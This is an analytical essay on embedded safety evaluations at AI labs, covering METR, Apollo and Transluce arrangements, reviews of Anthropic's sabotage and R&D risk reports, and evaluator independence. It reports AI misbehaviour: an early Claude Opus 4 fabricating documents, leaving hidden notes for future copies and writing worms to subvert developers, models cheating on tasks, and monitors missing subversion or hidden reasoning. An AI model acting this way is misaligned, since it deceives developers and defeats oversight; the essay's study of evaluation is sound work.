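The arrangements differ widely. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of OpenAI's terms, and Transluce describes its own arrangement in full in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration and staff | Systems open to it | Who sets the questions |
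|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | Ongoing; six staff | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | METR carries out its own risk assessments |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control | Four months; six staff | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Apollo tests its four claims, within agreed limits on access |
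| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers one run | Samples of that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | METR sets priorities within the run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Transluce, though OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
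| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Interpretability researchers, who publish as the work proceeds | Model internals | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR has the broadest access of these evaluators at Anthropic, and early results suggest that this makes a difference. In November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have had a much weaker basis for disagreeing.

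Even with this access, METR found that much of the evidence allowed more than one plausible interpretation, and that Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as its own. Readers have to take more on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. METR's employee-like arrangement is an exception even at Anthropic, whose other evaluators get less access.

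METR can choose what to look for in OpenAI's training run, revise its searches and design experiments to bring out bad behaviour, but OpenAI limited the first phase to its largest run. That is a sensible place to start, though it reveals little about the other runs. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce's pilot checks OpenAI's tests more than its models. Transluce planned to start in early December, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can bring some of its own tests and tools. It can take disagreements over access to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

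Goodfire's work is the furthest from an independent assessment. OpenAI's staff will use its findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. That seems right, though the work may still be useful.

### GovAI's seven design questions

Charnock, Williams and colleagues identify seven questions that a lab and its evaluators have to settle before an embedded evaluation begins.

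| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with the same access as comparable internal staff |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until the work is done; continuously | Continuously |
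| When do they assess? | When the lab chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four before work begins |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review happened; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
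| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board; a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

The most demanding recommendation is a continuous presence. The paper recommends it because labs keep changing their models, tools and monitors, so a finding can be out of date within weeks. A fixed end date also discourages evaluators from following up something unexpected. The investigators at OpenAI might have had to drop such a lead if the company had held them to two days. But people who share an office for a year may become reluctant to criticise each other, so the paper suggests that colleagues outside the lab periodically review the embedded team's findings.

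Where evaluators can't yet work in a lab continuously, a lab that decides when to invite them may do so when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule avoids this but gives the lab time to prepare. Unannounced visits, which food and nuclear inspectors already use, would show evaluators more of the lab's normal practice. They are harder to arrange in an AI lab, which may need to vet the visitors, set up their equipment and perhaps pause a large training run. A lab is unlikely to accept all that voluntarily.

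Evaluators can check the three sources of information against each other. A document may describe a monitor as working well, while a live test shows that an agent can get around it. Staff can explain how people actually use the system and where they think it is weak. But employees who know that an evaluator is listening may say less or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. The paper recommends that labs grant evaluators' requests for more information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should share with the evaluators.

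Embedding evaluators in the lab keeps sensitive material on its premises and equipment. But the evaluators may overhear conversations or notice projects unrelated to their work. The paper's remedies include separate workspaces and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. OpenAI's protocols have a cooling-off rule.

An AI lab that invites evaluators in may create records that later help someone sue it. In a comparable case, a US court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on the bank's data breach. A lab that keeps evaluators out avoids this risk, so as long as embedding is voluntary, the more cautious companies may end up bearing most of its legal costs.

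The recommendations are plausible, but the evidence behind them is thin. It consists mainly of two short visits and comparisons with industries in which inspectors often have legal powers. The authors recommend that every embedded evaluation test the lab's sandboxes and agent permissions, but they know of none that has done so yet. They thank Apollo's chief executive and its head of research for comments. People who hope to do this work know a lot about it, but they also stand to gain if it spreads.

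METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the paper's model, giving METR ongoing access nearly equal to that of the internal risk team. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce run for fixed periods and cover selected material. Transluce's escalation terms are good by the paper's standard because they provide a route to a board committee. METR's public account of its March visit to Anthropic described no formal process for cases where the company declined to act on a serious finding.

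The paper's longer-term proposals would let evaluators take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. They would also extend evaluators' work to protecting model weights and checking compliance with any agreement on the pace of development. The prospect of such reports to the government would make labs more hesitant to let evaluators in, which the paper acknowledges is a difficulty while participation is voluntary.

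### Apollo's four claims

Open-ended access leaves the problem of what to look for. Apollo's answer is to test the lab's specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) restricts the broad idea of scheming to one question: do models ever try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors? To continue safely, Apollo argues, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

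1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests and red teaming suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The developer would detect reasoning that led towards subversion.

To check the claim about training, an evaluator can test a series of checkpoints to find the two between which a suspicious behaviour appeared, then examine the data and tasks the model trained on between them. Sampling the training tasks may also reveal some that reward cheating. Anthropic has found a fault in training, a technical error that made rewards depend partly on the model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes. This pushes a model to write reasoning that scores well, which could make its reasoning less useful to monitors.

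Rerunning the lab's usual tests is not enough to detect a tendency towards subversion. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in an experimental model called "Hacker-Opus", but the model was strongly inclined to join a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator could use knowledge of how the old tests failed to write new ones.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. METR found that monitors caught 52% of misbehaviour on average without access to the model's reasoning, and 80% with it. Even at the higher rate, a single attempt at subversion would have a one-in-five chance of going unnoticed. If a model made three attempts and the monitor's chance of missing each was independent, the monitor would miss all three 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A clean record would then be good evidence against repeated attempts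 but rather weak evidence against a single one. Repeated attempts would also be harder to rule out if the model had learned to hide its reasoning.

These claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. One clear case of subversion in the logs would refute the claim about internal use, but confirming it would require good records of everything the model did. An evaluator with access to a small part of a training run can therefore find a serious problem, but can't vouch for the rest.

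Testing stated claims prevents the lab from redefining success after seeing the results, but it also narrows the evaluator's attention. The four claims cover subversion by the model, so a lab would need other assessments for misuse by customers, theft of the weights, and dangers that nobody has thought to make a claim about.

Apollo Research acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that a specialist group can develop those skills by working with several labs. This only works if external assessments become normal across the industry, because one cooperative lab would not give the evaluators enough to compare.

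### The dispute over OpenAI's pilots

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, praised the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but he concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

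Some evaluators agree that the access is limited. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo said the terms of its pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive conclusion. That risk is real because Apollo's method rests on four broad claims, though Apollo could still find evidence against one of them.

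Apollo Research took part anyway. It says OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work was an essential part of the pilot.

OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. It says assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation. For Apollo, these include models, training records, monitoring information, computing power and help from staff. OpenAI also says the programme meets its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, and takes the omission as a sign that the company may be retreating from it.

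OpenAI can be right about the Accord and still fall short of what Altman promised. The evaluators' statements are the strongest evidence that it has, since groups that want further access have little reason to antagonise OpenAI. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to be cautious about its trade secrets, but so does Anthropic, which a month earlier gave METR nearly the same access as its own risk team had. OpenAI's pilots still go well beyond the few days with a near-final model that Apollo had for GPT-6 Astra.

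Altman may still keep his promise if the later phases are broader. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using "broader and deeper" access, but they haven't finalised the details. Transluce has said it will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

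## What each side gains: information and influence

An outside evaluation can give the evaluator private knowledge, add to public knowledge, change what the lab does, and bring the lab expertise and credibility. It often brings some of these benefits without the others. For example, an evaluator may learn a great deal that it can't publish, or a lab may gain credibility from a review that led to no changes at the lab.

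### Who learns what, and who gains credit

METR published some of what it learned through its private access for the four-company risk report. It concluded that the labs' agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively looking for one. METR says the access allowed it to state this limit on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects".

A lab gets skilled criticism that it might struggle to find among its own staff, as OpenAI did in the gpt-oss review. It also gets credit for inviting the critics, even when they are harsh. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its system card included Apollo Research's damning assessment of an early version of the model. Fortune (2025) reported the assessment, but also contrasted Anthropic's full safety report with the late or missing reports for which Google and OpenAI had been criticized.

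Evaluators gain standing too. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR thanks its donors and lists new hires from top PhD programmes and a New York Times profile alongside its research. None of this is improper, but it means both sides can benefit from an evaluation that makes no model safer.

### A test for influence

Claims that outsiders influence labs are hard to judge. A reasonable test is whether the claim names a decision or document that changed because of the outsider. "The lab valued our feedback" fails this test, but "The lab planned to do X, we objected, and it did Y" passes if there is evidence for each part.

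It is hard to show that a lab made a change because of an outsider, since the lab may have been about to make it anyway. The evidence is strongest when the lab had already committed to a different answer before the outsider spoke. Improving a document is a smaller achievement than making a practice safer, because a lab can correct a document without changing the model it describes.

The gpt-oss review passes because it changed OpenAI's procedure. Outside tests of labs' internal monitoring also led OpenAI to widen its monitoring. The Apollo and METR cases at Anthropic are more mixed, and the public record has enough information to examine them in detail.

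### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming, and Apollo advised against deploying that version, either publicly or inside the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), the model had fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes to future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo had never seen a frontier model engage in so much strategic deception. Quartz quotes Apollo's finding that the model was "much more proactive in its subversion attempts than past models".

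Apollo objected to how often this version of the model deceived people when doing so would help it reach a goal. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

Anthropic released a later version, with mitigations that the early one lacked. It wrote in the system card that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen. It attributed most of the behaviour to the early version being too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The company had not yet fixed this fault when Apollo ran its tests, most of which involved such prompts. Anthropic did not have Apollo test the final version, so nobody can compare Apollo's results before and after the fix.

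Apollo's influence in this case is easy to overrate. Anthropic didn't release the early version that Apollo advised against releasing, but labs rarely release early versions, and Anthropic says it already knew about the problem. Apollo may have made the fix more urgent or more thorough. Anthropic (2025) included an appendix in a later report on how early alignment evaluations had influenced training, so such tests evidently fed into its work, but this doesn't show that Apollo changed the release decision. The effect of the advice against internal use is even harder to assess, because outsiders can see which version Anthropic sold but not which versions its staff used.

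Apollo's assessment clearly added to public knowledge, because without it readers of the system card would have had only Anthropic's description of how the early version behaved. The test also helped the next evaluator. When METR reviewed Anthropic's safety case for Opus 4 that summer, Anthropic allowed METR to talk to Apollo about what Apollo had seen.

### October 2025: METR agrees with the conclusion

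A risk report is a lab's written argument about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's pilot report, in the summer of 2025, was about sabotage, which Anthropic defined as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

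METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked this argument over about two months. METR saw the unredacted report, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. It also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning, and that Anthropic knew of no special tools or methods that would bring out hidden abilities.

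METR wanted to compare the answers with the beliefs of employees who hadn't seen them, but it interviewed only one before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for newer models, which were part of the case that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

The checklist produced the clearest example of influence in any of METR's reviews. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later disclosed publicly how it had dealt with such pressure in several models.

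This case meets every part of the test, since Anthropic had given one answer, METR questioned it, and Anthropic replaced it with a less comfortable one. The effect on training is less certain. METR had recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure on reasoning, and found it promising that Anthropic suggested steps in that direction. But Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed further exposure of its models' reasoning to grading. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) described the amount as "quite a lot".

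METR counted six "significant" issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier draft of its review, and three significant and nine minor ones in the published version. Significant issues created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the conclusion. More changed than these figures show, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic had settled others in conversation.

Some objections were about weak reasoning. Anthropic had treated Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign of limited ability, but a model that users can trick may still be good at long tasks. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of the steps a model would need to take to sabotage safety research or poison training data.

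METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic assumed that a model with a deceptive plan would have to work it out in writing. METR thought training might have taught Opus 4 to act on bad motives almost by instinct, without writing anything incriminating. The model might also recognise a test without saying so. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and the limits of Opus 4, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

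### March 2026: better arguments, same evidence

Anthropic then committed to writing a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, saying it did not want to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". METR objected that the first report under this commitment, on Claude Opus 4.6, still relied on that kind of assessment.

METR received a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 11 February and sent criticisms on 25 February. Anthropic produced a revised version on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists each objection METR dropped after the revision. METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

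METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues concerned Anthropic's claim that training was unlikely to have given the model dangerous goals. Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning, but METR pointed out that such goals could also come from pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, or from later training on example answers. METR mostly agreed with the claim in its original review and agreed without reservation after the revision.

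For the other significant issue, METR had asked Anthropic to specify which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, preferably in a form that a test could disprove. These changes count as influence on a document. They improved Anthropic's argument but gave nobody new information about what Opus 4.6 would do.

Two larger objections remained after the revision. METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, since they had missed some minor misbehaviour. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR had found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. If Anthropic's tests could miss minor problems, they might also miss worse ones,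 especially if the model could tell that the scenarios were artificial. METR therefore remained "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

METR's other large objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

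### May 2026: right conclusion, inadequate support

The survey mattered even more to the next argument METR examined. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed several catastrophic risks from its models, including the risk that a model could automate research and development, which might advance technology faster than society could cope with. Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model was very low. It relied mainly on the staff survey because its models had scored too well on most of its autonomy tests for those tests to be useful.

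For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the survey questions, details of how it had followed up with participants, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR also reused private information from its March review for this one.

The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have picked the same answer as one who thought it was 1%, so sixteen such answers would not show that the chance was very low.

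The wording may also have influenced people's answers, because the question appeared in a table about the capabilities of a human researcher "that we don't expect to see" in the model over the next three months.

Eleven of the 16 participants chose "unlikely" straight away. Three said such a replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers. Four then put the chance below 50%, and the fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic nonetheless reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR objected that following up only with people whose answers implied higher risk could push the results towards lower risk. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

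More generally, METR's own randomised trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument, because AI could be dangerous in this way without completely replacing researchers. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only decided what to study, progress could still accelerate enormously. Anthropic also used AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, but didn't argue that AI research would be automated first.

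METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field after months of public use. This is a sensible way to judge a model already on the market, but it is not much help in judging the next model before its release, when nobody has months of experience with it.

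METR shared its original review with Anthropic on 27 April, along with an updated version that allowed for the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. It expected Anthropic to disclose that one participant had never directly answered the key question, and to describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. METR therefore removed one significant issue and one minor one, and had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. It kept its other criticisms of the survey and the argument, and still judged the evidence inadequate.

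METR had a small influence on this report. It got Anthropic to agree to describe a weak survey accurately, but not to provide a stronger basis for the conclusion, at least not in that report.

### Advice without power

METR finished all three of its reviews after Anthropic had released the models, so the reviews could not have affected those releases. Apollo tested Opus 4 early enough to affect the release decision, but an outside evaluator can only advise, so Apollo would have had to persuade Anthropic not to release the model.

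Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on how to select outside reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not requested one for the August 2026 report and thinks it should next time. But even a review requested by the trust would not by itself block a model.

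A lab can also choose which advice to follow, and advice that takes little effort to follow has an obvious advantage. In October 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic develop ways to set upper limits on models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. Four months later, Anthropic was relying on its own survey. In March, METR asked for something more rigorous and said that suitable tests were still feasible. It also complained that Anthropic's summary of the survey, "0 of 16", overstated the result because five people had originally answered differently. Anthropic kept that wording in its March revision, and METR had to return to the survey in May.

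The 2025 pilot report's conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards against sabotage. The report on Opus 4.6 dropped this condition. In March, METR also asked Anthropic to restore it, which would have taken only a sentence or two, but the revised version still omitted it. METR's reviews don't explain why. Anthropic may have had a good reason, or it may have been reluctant to publish a condition that it couldn't control.

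By August 2026, Anthropic had a better measure of whether AI could replace its researchers. According to Mowshowitz, its new benchmark tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. METR had been asking for something close to this, a numerical threshold that a model can visibly cross. The resemblance suggests that METR influenced Anthropic but doesn't show it, since Anthropic's older tests had stopped being useful and it had its own reasons to want such a threshold.

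Anthropic's internal reviewers make it harder to attribute changes in the 2025 pilot report to METR. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR both reviewed the report, and Anthropic says it edited the report in response. If both groups made the same criticism, METR's contribution may have been to make that criticism harder to ignore.

Incidents can also change a lab's risk assessment more than reviewers do. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and retroactively changed its rating for February to "low". METR had agreed in March that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". A good reviewer can find flaws in a lab's argument and still share the lab's mistaken confidence in the conclusion.

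### Private advice and public criticism

One argument for working with labs is that private advice achieves more than public criticism. A lab can correct a mistake more easily before it has defended it in public, and its staff can discuss evidence that they couldn't publish. For example, when METR asked Anthropic about training pressure, public critics couldn't have challenged the answer because they didn't know Anthropic had given it.

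Private discussion can also keep an evaluator from pursuing a mistaken objection. In March, METR withdrew an objection after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had. METR had also asked whether the model wrote down its reasoning when it decided to cheat on impossible tasks, and it dropped that objection after Anthropic said the model generally did.

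The objection to this view is that outsiders cannot check private influence. They don't know what explanation satisfied METR about the refusals, so they have to trust that it was a good one. When an evaluator says nothing in public, outsiders can't tell which advice the lab took and which it ignored. The evaluator may not be able to judge its own influence either, because lab staff can thank it for every suggestion and act only on the convenient ones. The influence of public criticism is also hard to prove, since companies seldom admit that a critic changed their minds, but anyone can see what the critic asked for and whether the company did it.

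An evaluator can advise privately and still publish its advice. One of METR's findings in March shows why this is worthwhile. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a sabotage test, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the test than the reported score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the score, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Because METR published this, readers could adjust their confidence too.

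METR's 2026 reviews make its influence easier to check than its 2025 review did. In October 2025, METR published counts of the objections in its earlier draft. In 2026, it published the original reviews alongside the updated ones and listed what it had removed and why. METR (2026) recommends using the original, which judges Anthropic's report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the updated version, Anthropic's report would have appeared to need less correction than it did, and readers would not have seen METR's contribution.

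This approach depends on the lab's consent. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but didn't exercise it. The approach also works best for documents, where a reader can compare one draft with the next. Decisions about training or releasing a model seldom leave a public record of what the lab would otherwise have done.

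## Independence: money, ties and the need to be invited back

Outsiders rarely see all the evidence behind an evaluator's report, so they have to decide how much to trust the evaluator. An evaluator has independence of judgement if it would report the same findings whether or not the lab liked them. It has the appearance of independence if someone who knew its finances and relationships would see no good reason to expect bias.

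A researcher with close friends at a lab may still judge it fairly, while one with no visible connection may be swayed by the hope of a job there. Independence of judgement makes a finding more reliable, but outsiders can't observe it, and people often don't notice their own bias. Rules about independence therefore deal mainly with things outsiders can check, such as who pays whom.

### Five ways to lose independence

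Payment by the lab is the most obvious problem. A lab that hires and pays its evaluator can hire a gentler one next time. An evaluator that wants another contract therefore has a reason to soften its findings, even if its fee doesn't depend on them.

Equity can bias even an evaluator that doesn't care about future contracts. If its staff own shares in the lab, they lose money when a harsh report delays a product. A lab that owns part of its evaluator may also have a say in how the evaluator operates.

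An evaluator might also sell the lab a different service, or sell its own customers products that use the lab's models. It could then lose far more than the evaluation fee by reporting a serious fault. Companies that write benchmarks for labs can have the same conflict of interest.

Personal and career ties are harder to regulate. People tend to go easy on friends, partners, former colleagues and possible future employers. An organisation can disclose these ties and keep staff who have them off an assessment, but in a small field it may run out of qualified people.

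An evaluator that takes no money from a lab still depends on the lab for access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies influenced its four-company risk report.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Embedded evaluators can't be fully independent operationally, since they work on the lab's systems and need its permission to be there.

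### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on who should pay a tester comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send a report to both the factory and the regulator.

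This system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Even so, factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). That was well below the cost of collecting and analysing the samples, so some auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

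The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a modified system:

| | Ordinary audits | Modified audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | By random assignment |
| Source of payment | The factory | A central pool |
| Typical fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew about | 20% of readings, without warning |
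| Reward for accuracy | None | Fees of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees from the second year |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the re-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers scored auditors on how far their readings differed from the re-checks. The most accurate half earned the highest fee and the least accurate quarter earned the lowest, which kept the average at 45,000 rupees.

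To check the accuracy of ordinary audits, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories in the ordinary system. In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than implausibly clean ones. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in the air), but the true figure was 59%.

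The modified system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average emissions from factories in that system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms were more truthful about the factories that had not hired them, so the difference did not simply come from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

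### What the experiment means for AI

The experiment is strong evidence that the same auditors can behave differently when the client no longer chooses and pays them. It also shows that certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence can fail to produce honest reports. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If lawmakers let each lab pick its own auditor, auditors who want to be rehired will have much the same incentives as auditors had under Gujarat's old system.

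One remedy would be a fund that collects contributions from several labs and pays evaluators a fixed rate, so that no single lab could cut off an evaluator's income. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled payment but is paying Accenture directly because no such fund exists yet.

The researchers made all their changes as a package and could not measure each one's effect, so the experiment doesn't show that pooled payment works by itself. They argue that the changes supported one another. Without random assignment, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Without re-checks, a factory could more easily bribe the auditor, and without an adequate fee, the auditor might not be able to afford proper measurements. An AI fund that paid evaluators but let labs choose among them would leave the leniency problem in place. METR is already in roughly this position,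 since donors pay for its work and labs decide whether to admit it.

Re-checks would also be harder to arrange for AI. Two competent teams measuring emissions from the same chimney can expect similar results, but METR's and Anthropic's scores for the same model on research tasks differed by more than a factor of two. A fund that rewarded evaluators for agreeing with each other might reward a shared mistake. There is also no legal limit on catastrophic risk against which an evaluator could check a lab.

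AI evaluators are more likely to make many small choices in the lab's favour than to invent numbers. They might stop looking for problems a little early, accept a doubtful explanation or soften a sentence. A second team could miss these choices even if it repeated every test in the report.

Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar factories, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model for scheming. A lab would have to give a randomly assigned tester access to its secrets. A government or an industry body could still assign testers, but labs would have to give up choosing their own.

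Enforcement may be the biggest difference. The regulator in Gujarat could fine a factory, close it or have its electricity cut off, and it saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues think factories cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to get more accurate reports. An AI lab that gets a bad report from a voluntary evaluator mainly risks embarrassment. Better incentives for evaluators might therefore make their reports more honest without making the labs much safer. The researchers also warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

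### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026, days after Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators "such as METR" at Anthropic, the newsletter writer SE Gyges argued that METR could not do the job. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) criticizes METR's independence, size and lack of authority.

Gyges considers the social ties the most serious problem. The main evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited firm would normally count as conflicted, and that the accountant's managers shouldn't have that sort of history with the firm's managers either. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic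 by this standard.

METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers can't tell from it how many of the people assessing Anthropic have friends there. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. They found that better incentives made auditors more truthful, but they did not study friendships. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. Gyges suggests that it also hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That would be a fairly cheap way to test the accusation.

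Gyges's second premise is that METR is too small. METR had told the press it had about 35 employees, and Gyges believed only a tiny fraction of them worked directly on evaluating models. Anthropic has thousands of employees and millions of users, so Gyges doubts that METR could even record what the company is doing.

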